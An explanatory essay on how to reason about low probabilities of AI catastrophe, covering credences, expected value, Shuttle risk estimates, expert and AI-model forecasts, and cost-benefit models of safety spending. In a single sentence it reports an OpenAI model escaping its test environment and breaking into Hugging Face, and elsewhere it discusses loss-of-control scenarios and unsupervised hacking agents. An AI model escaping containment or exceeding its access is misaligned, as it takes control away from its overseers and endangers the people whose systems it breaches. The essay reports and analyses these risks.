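# How to reason about low but nonzero probabilities of catastrophic harm from advanced AI

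## Probability, expected value and the size of small numbers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some people who study them think that more advanced systems could do enormous harm. Others think this is unlikely, though many of them don't rule it out, and a small chance of something terrible is hard to reason about. It might justify great sacrifices, a few modest precautions or nothing at all, depending on how small the chance is and what anyone can do about it.

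The harm could happen in several ways. People could misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons. Humans could also lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Or the systems could fail in places that depend heavily on them, such as hospitals and power grids.

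Arguments about chances of this sort rest on a few ideas from probability theory and economics, none of them peculiar to AI.

### Credence

No AI system has ever wiped out humanity, so we can't estimate the probability by counting past cases. Counting works well for coins and car engines, and one view, frequentism, defines a probability as the share of cases in some class in which the event happened. But many events happen only once or never. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose frequency of heads must be either 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a frequentist, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, a conclusion few doctors or patients could accept.

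A frequency also depends on the reference class, the set of past events used to calculate it. A man estimating his chance of living to 80 will get one answer from the records of all men, another from those of non-smokers, and perhaps a third from those of philosophy professors. The choice is harder for an unprecedented event, since no class obviously fits.

The main alternative treats a probability as a degree of belief, or credence. A person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, and people can have credences about next year's election as well as about a coin toss. Philosophers have traditionally tied credences to bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out a simple version, in which someone with a credence of 0.02 in an event should be willing to pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Some people have a range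 of fair prices in mind instead of a single one, and their credence is then an imprecise range too.

Bets also give a reason for credences to obey the rules of probability. A person with a credence of 0.75 that something will happen and 0.30 that it won't will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so the person has paid $105 for a certain $100.

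Bets are an awkward way to measure how probable someone thinks a catastrophe is, because the winner may not survive to collect. In 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended during that August's solar eclipse. Partly to avoid problems of this kind, philosophers often ask only what price a person would regard as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

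Coherence alone is a weak test of a person's probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it allows someone to be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. Probabilities must also respond to evidence. A person who learns something new should drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up the others in proportion, but two people who start with different probabilities can do this correctly and still disagree. Philosophers have long argued over how much reason limits the probabilities a person can start with.

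Some Bayesians also require regularity, which means giving everything possible a probability above zero. If they are right, a nonzero probability of AI catastrophe means only that one is possible, which is also true of many things people don't worry about. A decision should depend on how large the probability is and how good the evidence for it is.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

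expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A ticket with a 2% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $2. In standard decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, provided the values measure how much each outcome matters.

Seat belts show how the rule applies to a very small probability. Suppose that fastening a belt before a ten-mile drive lowers the driver's chance of dying on the trip by 1 in 10 million, which is about the right order of magnitude for American roads. A driver with 40 years left to live has about 1.26 billion seconds left. One ten-millionth of that is 126 seconds, so the belt adds about two minutes of life on average and takes perhaps three seconds to fasten. It makes no difference on almost every trip, but a driver who left it off because 1 in 10 million is "practically zero" would be making a mistake. Over 50,000 such trips, the chance that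 the belt saves the driver's life is about 1 in 200.

Suppose a family owns a $400,000 house that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $200 a year, and an insurer must charge more than that to stay in business. The family therefore loses money on average by buying insurance, but the purchase can still be sensible because losing the house would hurt them more than 2,000 times as much as losing $200. To account for this, economists calculate expected values in utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person concerned.

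In terms of expected deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million lives is equivalent to the certain loss of a thousand. Many people accept this equivalence at ordinary scales, but there is disagreement about whether it should still hold when the probability is tiny and the loss is almost unlimited.

Governments weighing safety rules usually compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains it with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Most of the evidence comes from labour markets, where economists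 compare wages in more and less dangerous jobs. EPA (2024) recommends a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, but the 26 estimates behind it range from $1.3 million to $30 million and come from studies dated 1974 to 1991. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), from the US Department of Transportation, gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. All these figures describe what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk, so applying them to an event that might kill everyone at once requires a large extrapolation.

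### The scale of small probabilities

Small probabilities are easier to compare as runs of luck with a fair coin. Each extra head in a row halves the chance.

| Probability | Heads in a row | A risk of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | Rain on a day when the forecast gives it a 10% chance |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | Losing a Space Shuttle on a single flight, by the estimate of NASA's working engineers |
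| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | Dying in a road crash in the United States in a given year |
| 1 in a million | 20 | Being struck by lightning in the United States in a given year |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | The most that aviation regulators accept, per hour of flight, for a system failure that would destroy an airliner |
| 1 in 100 billion billion (10⁻²⁰) | 66 | No documented risk; the territory of thought experiments |

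Philosophers use probabilities like the one in the last row in examples such as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every other consideration. Nobody could measure a real-world risk that small by waiting for it to happen.

In ordinary speech, "low" can describe almost any probability in the table, even though 1 in 100 is ten million times as likely as 1 in a billion. Moving down one row can change a decision. If a billion lives are at stake, a 1 in a million chance means 1,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in a billion chance means one.

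People who all call a risk low can still disagree about its size by a factor of 1,000, as happened with the Space Shuttle. After Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official inquiry's report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For a failure of the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000 and management 1 in 100,000.

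Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials set this record aside, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

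A disagreement this large could last because successful flights did little to settle it. Twenty-four Shuttle missions had returned safely before Challenger's last one. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was still 79%, so both camps should have expected a clean record. Near misses were better evidence. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the booster rockets' rubber seals, which the design did not allow for, but officials concluded from the flights' safe return that the erosion was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

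### Risk per year and risk per century

A probability means little without a period of time. If an event has the same probability p in every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, then the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Two people may therefore hold the same view when one speaks of a 1 in 1,000 risk, meaning per year, and the other of a risk of nearly 1 in 10, meaning per century. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answer for small risks over short periods, but it increasingly overstates the risk as the total grows. A risk of 1% a year for a century comes to about 63%, not 100%.

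The formula suits hazards that stay roughly constant, such as asteroid strikes, but it suits a new technology less well. The danger might peak within a decade or two and then fall as people learn to manage it, or it might rise every year as the technology spreads. In either case, one has to multiply the separate chances of getting through each year, and one can infer little about any particular year from a figure for the coming century.

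### What counts as a catastrophe

The event needs to be defined as carefully as the period. Severe harm, the loosest category, covers anything that kills or injures large numbers of people or does damage on a similar scale. The main forecasting studies on AI define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive, now more than 800 million. COVID-19 killed well under 1%. The Black Death may have killed 200 million people, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) equates to four billion deaths today. That toll is at the high end of historians' estimates, but half as many deaths would still be well above the 10% threshold.

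An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death was not one, because humanity recovered. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so the worry must be about premature extinction. Some outcomes could also be about as bad as extinction even if humanity survived. A war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to bare subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take control of the whole world permanently.

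The words "never" and "for good" are hard to apply, because people living under such a regime could not be sure that it would last. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on the loss of expected value, so that an event can count as an existential catastrophe because of what it makes likely, even if things later turn out better. People also disagree about how bad premature extinction would be. The loss looks immense if we add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, but is much less clear on some theories in which only effects on particular people matter.

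The Black Death was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without being a global one in the forecasters' sense, because it might come to power while killing far fewer than one person in ten. A forecaster can put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI this century at 5% and the chance of extinction at 0.5% without contradiction, and someone who hears only one figure could easily mistake it for the other.

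## From whether AI is dangerous to how dangerous it is

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, a colleague, then warned that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports all three posts. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*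 (2026).

Some people took the posts for marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked and that some of it could be publicity. But the news site GDN Online also described the debate as moving from whether AI poses a risk to how big the risk is.

### Why a yes or no settles little

Almost everyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe puts it above 0% and below 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". None of these estimates justifies ruling out that AI could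 wipe out humanity, but it is hard to think of a law that all four men would support on that basis.

"Non-zero" has the same weakness. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports a remark by Jack Clark that would be true whether the probability were 1 in 2 or 1 in a billion. Scribner also summarized the Anthropic researchers' statements as a "non-zero chance," which left out the one part of Hubinger's post that LeCun would dispute.

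The answer to "could it happen?" also doesn't show how large the risk is. It would still be yes if the risk rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, so it wouldn't help a government choose between a reporting rule and a ban.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described moving from asking whether AI is dangerous to asking how dangerous it is. In January 2025, his main argument against worrying was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) counts this among the arguments that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He agreed to advise a new institute when a colleague who was giving up mathematics for AI safety invited him. He was less worried than his colleague, but he did not know how worried he should be and wanted more people to work on finding out.

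### What an estimate has to specify

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that experts often make forecasts too vague to check. "A currency crisis may come soon", for example, has no deadline and no definition of a crisis. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Tetlock's remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a date. An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe needs both, as well as a specified cause and the forecaster's assumptions about how AI will progress and how people will respond.

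Hubinger's post specified the harm fairly clearly with "all humans", but Marks's phrase was looser. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be as bad as extinction. A permanent world dictatorship is one possible answer, but a reader can't tell what Marks had in mind. "Doom" is no clearer, because some people use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Figures can change meaning as a result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute, whose own survey questions are much more careful, later cited this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

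Dates get lost just as easily. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, while Hubinger's was about September 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade means about 1% a year, whereas 10% by the end of 2030 means about 2.4% a year. Repeating the phrase "within the next decade" can also shift the deadline, because the ten years seem to start whenever someone reads it.

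The post was less specific about the cause. It mentioned only "AI", although Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that he was worried about AI using its own abilities to build a smarter version of itself, but he did not explain how the people would die. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks "AI" is far too broad a word for the danger. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that the real concern is a narrow class of agents, programs that repeatedly query a language model for the next action and then carry it out. The worrying ones have hacking tools and few safety checks, and they run for days without supervision. Newport would stop building those and keep the rest. He doubts that such agents could become the self-improving systems Hubinger had in mind.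 His proposal would make sense if he has identified the cause correctly, but it might do little about those systems.

Hubinger also didn't say whether his 10% already allows for the chance that governments halt the most dangerous work, or is the risk if nobody does. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the words "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's claim. The addition matters because, if there were an even chance that proper safeguards would arrive in time, and they worked perfectly, a 10% risk overall would be a 20% risk without them. Hubinger also wrote "more than" 10%, which is only a lower limit and is consistent with an estimate of 11% or 90%.

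Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He gave no date or probability.

A more complete version appears in a poll that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio drew up. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in relevant ways:

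- P(A), that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford;
- P(B), that if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal;
- P(C), that if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- P(D), that existing defences will protect humanity even if one of these things happens.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

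P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Someone who answers 50%, 80%, 50% and 90% gets a risk of 4.5%. A second person who gives the same first three answers but is 99% sure of the defences gets 0.45%. A third person who differs from the first only in putting A at 5% also gets 0.45%.

If a pollster asked only for the total, the second and third people would give the same answer. But news of a cheap superhuman system would alarm the third person far more than the second, while a failure of the world's cyber defences would alarm the second far more than the third. The poll's definition of harm is weaker, because Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic along with mass death, so two people could still be answering about different events.

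### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel, known as LEAP, that answers these more careful questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters, and members of the public. In the ninth wave, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about harms of very different sizes.

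The smaller of the two harms in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

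At about $10 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, so the death half of that threshold is about 200 times lower than the $100 billion half. A single airliner crash caused by AI would meet it. The 62% is therefore a forecast of a serious accident or attack, and is little guide to the chance of mass death.

The larger harm was a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which deaths passed the 10% threshold within five years. The institute also asked what the chances would be if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

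| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one over the longer periods, and about twelve times as high by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not quite measure the effect of speeding up AI. The institute says only that the comparison partly identifies the added risk.

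Forecasters disagreed more about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold of killing 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before then. Their low estimates therefore depend partly on people reacting to those warnings. If governments ignored the warnings because the estimates were low, one of the reasons for the low estimates would no longer hold.

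The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had been whether governments would "crack down on AI", people would have argued over the answer.

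Defining the cause was also difficult. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. Some forecasters gave AI a large share of the total because they expected it to play a part in nearly any catastrophe. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were substantial risks in themselves. If a terrorist uses an AI system's advice to start a pandemic, these two groups may well disagree about the cause, even if they agree on all the facts.

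### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a second set of forecasts, made by AI models. The *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks on a single scale, and takes at most one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four.

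AIRO defines a global catastrophe nearly as LEAP does, but its wording requires AI to be the "proximate" cause. Its forecasts on 10 September were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2030 figure is close to the human experts' 0.3%, but the 2050 figure is three times their 2%. The questions differed slightly, and the models made their forecasts three months after the experts, following a summer in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the later date and how much from the difference in forecasters.

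The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and one of the four was lower than the median human expert's. Harford gives a later reading of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, in a column last edited on 23 September and posted in October. If the 2050 figure did fall from 6% to under 5% in about two weeks, it would be unwise to rely much on any single week's number.

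Each model also forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risk if progress beats that forecast. In September, the estimated risk by 2030 was 0.47%. It was 1.42 times as high, about 0.67%, when each model assumed a level of progress that it gave only a one in four chance of being exceeded.

### Severity and time

The forecasts make more sense as points on a curve than as competing answers to one question. Each point is the probability that AI will have caused at least a given level of harm by a given date. That probability can't fall as the date moves later or rise as the harm gets worse. For example, LEAP's median expert gives 62% for the smaller event and 2% for a global catastrophe, both by 2050.

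This lets us compare Hubinger's estimate with the panel's, even though they answered different questions. Anyone who thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everybody by 2036 must also think it has a more than 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is at least five times the median expert's figure. It is also at least twice the median in the rapid scenario, so expecting faster progress can't explain the whole difference. Hubinger must also think that a very capable AI would be more dangerous than the typical panellist does.

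How the risk is distributed over time also matters. AIRO's September figures were 0.01% for the next 12 months and 12.3% for the period to 2100, so someone could cite the same forecasts for a risk of 1 in 10,000 or about 1 in 8. Averaged within each period, the models' forecasts imply a risk of roughly 0.1% a year up to 2030, nearly 0.3% from 2031 to 2050, and a little over 0.1% after that. They therefore place the highest annual risk in the 2030s and 2040s. The human experts' medians imply a much flatter path, at less than 0.1% a year throughout.

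Experts can seem to disagree more than they do when readers forget where on the curve each figure belongs. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 risks carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the highest chance at about one in five. LEAP's experts gave a figure about 70 times smaller than that, 0.3% by 2030, for a similar period.

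Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Axios described the one-in-five risk as AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. A system might gain such capabilities without anyone using them, and LEAP's threshold is more than 100 times a death toll of five million. The 18 risks also overlap. Treating them as independent would imply a chance of 85% or more that at least one turns catastrophic within five years, which is a good reason not to combine them that way.

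### What the number is good for

A graded answer is useful partly because it can change by degrees. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results is less likely to come only from a change in who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of this kind may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

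Harford argues that another advantage of asking about smaller harms is that people can observe them and learn from them. LEAP's figures give a rough idea of how much they would learn. Experts gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. This implies a chance of about 15% by 2031. If 2031 passes without such an event, a forecaster who held exactly these views should lower the 2050 figure from 62% to about 55%. A few years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence of safety, much like the Space Shuttle's early run of successful flights. An early disaster would be much more informative, particularly if it showed whether governments respond to warnings as some of the panel expect.

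Numbers also let people disagree without dividing into believers and sceptics. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%, they can look for the assumption that separates them, as Bengio's poll encourages, and may find that they disagree only about how well existing defences would work.

But a figure like 0.47% looks more exact than it is. It is the median of four estimates, and including a different model in the ensemble might have changed it. Shendruk complains that even a round 10% has a scientific authority it hasn't earned, and Hinton calls all such estimates, presumably including his own, wild guesses. A perfectly specified forecast can still be badly wrong, so the clarity of these estimates doesn't settle whether they are reliable enough to guide policy.

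People may also interpret a probability differently than the speaker intended. Inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Axios compares this with Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would take that as a reason to stop the programme, and would not much care whether the figure came from crash records or general uncertainty.

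A forecast can be accurate but about the wrong thing. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate, but they had not considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Similarly, even if the probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 were correctly put at 2%, a government could not tell from that number whether to restrict hacking agents, slow down self-improving systems or strengthen its defences against pandemics.

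A government also needs to know how far each measure would lower the risk. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the danger, but he still thinks the new institute's work is worthwhile. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. That figure is right only if he means 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points and save about 800,000 expected lives. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would save the same expected number of lives whether the total risk was 1% or 30%.

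## The view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough

Gowers got eight million expected lives saved by multiplying a small cut in risk by the number of people alive. Governments do a similar calculation when they decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost, and some economists and philosophers think it is enough to guide AI policy too. In their view, a chance of catastrophe around 1% justifies large spending to protect people now living, even if we place no value on future generations.

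### A package worth its price

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case for the United States. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the forecasters' 10%. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Each disaster would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

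Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a package of protective measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and suppose that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start of the decade and the benefit arrives only at the end, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Counting only Americans who are already alive reduces this to $517 billion, still more than the cost.

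Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose most of these assumptions to be unfavourable to the package. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, which makes the benefits 20 times the cost, given a central estimate of the value of life and a 3% discount rate. They prefer this argument to one based on future generations, partly because voters would reject the sacrifices the latter could require.

However, only up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for defences against pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, a $10 billion AI programme would be worth its price if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but someone still has to show that a particular programme would achieve it.

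The whole package breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 points by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This may well be right, but it is their judgement and nobody has measured it.

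### From a 1% risk to 15.8% of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks for the best amount to spend instead of testing one package. He starts by assuming that a life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. But the $10 million covers all the years someone has left, perhaps 40, so it makes sense to spread the payment over time. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, the payment comes to 5–10% of income a year.

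Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues only that people have accepted large costs to avoid a risk of that size, not that this was the right amount.

The $100,000 would be a fair price for removing the whole risk. Since money might remove only some of it, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption and reducing the danger. The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, this happens when

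s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, dividing $10 million by the average American's $56,000 a year to get about 180. He first tries an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which he considers low. The best level of spending would then be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

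In the full model, the effectiveness of further spending depends on how much people have already spent. The baseline has a 1% chance of extinction, which comes all at once after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a year's GDP would cut it from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

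| Change from the baseline | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

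Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1%.

The average depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose, and it rose to 20.7% when he let the risk go as high as 10%. The average is also not quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation resembles the real world, and the best single budget is not generally the average of the best budgets for each simulation.

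### Why "nonzero" is not sufficient

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones gave "the fact that it's there and not zero" as a reason for action, since life is so valuable. His model is more demanding than that. It gives no spending at all when

ξT × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP is people's willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5 and T is 10. Adjusted for discounting and the ten years that will have passed, the rest of an average life is worth about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, so WTP is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

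Willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, so if the risk were a third as large, the left side of the condition would be 1. That puts the break-even risk at about 0.33%, or about 0.24% with the exact term for effectiveness instead of the approximation. Below the break-even risk, even the first dollar does more good as ordinary consumption than as spending to reduce the risk.

A risk of 0.1% fails the cost-benefit test, although it amounts to about eight million expected deaths worldwide. A risk of 1% can also fail if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. The result depends on the product of the risk, the value of the lives and the effectiveness of the spending, and a large value for one of them can't make up for another that is close to zero.

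Current forecasts don't clearly fall above or below this break-even point. The expert panel gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2050. If AI killed exactly a tenth of humanity in such a catastrophe, the average person's risk of dying would be 0.2%, a little below the break-even point. If it killed everyone, the risk would be 2%, far above it.

Jones's published spending percentages also look too high given his own value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs more than a year and a half of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to arise because the equations include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including the full cost removes T from the condition for zero spending to be best, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. In the baseline, ξ ×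 WTP is 0.3, so the best spending is zero. The break-even risk rises tenfold, to between 2.4% and 3.3%, and most of the simulations would also give zero.

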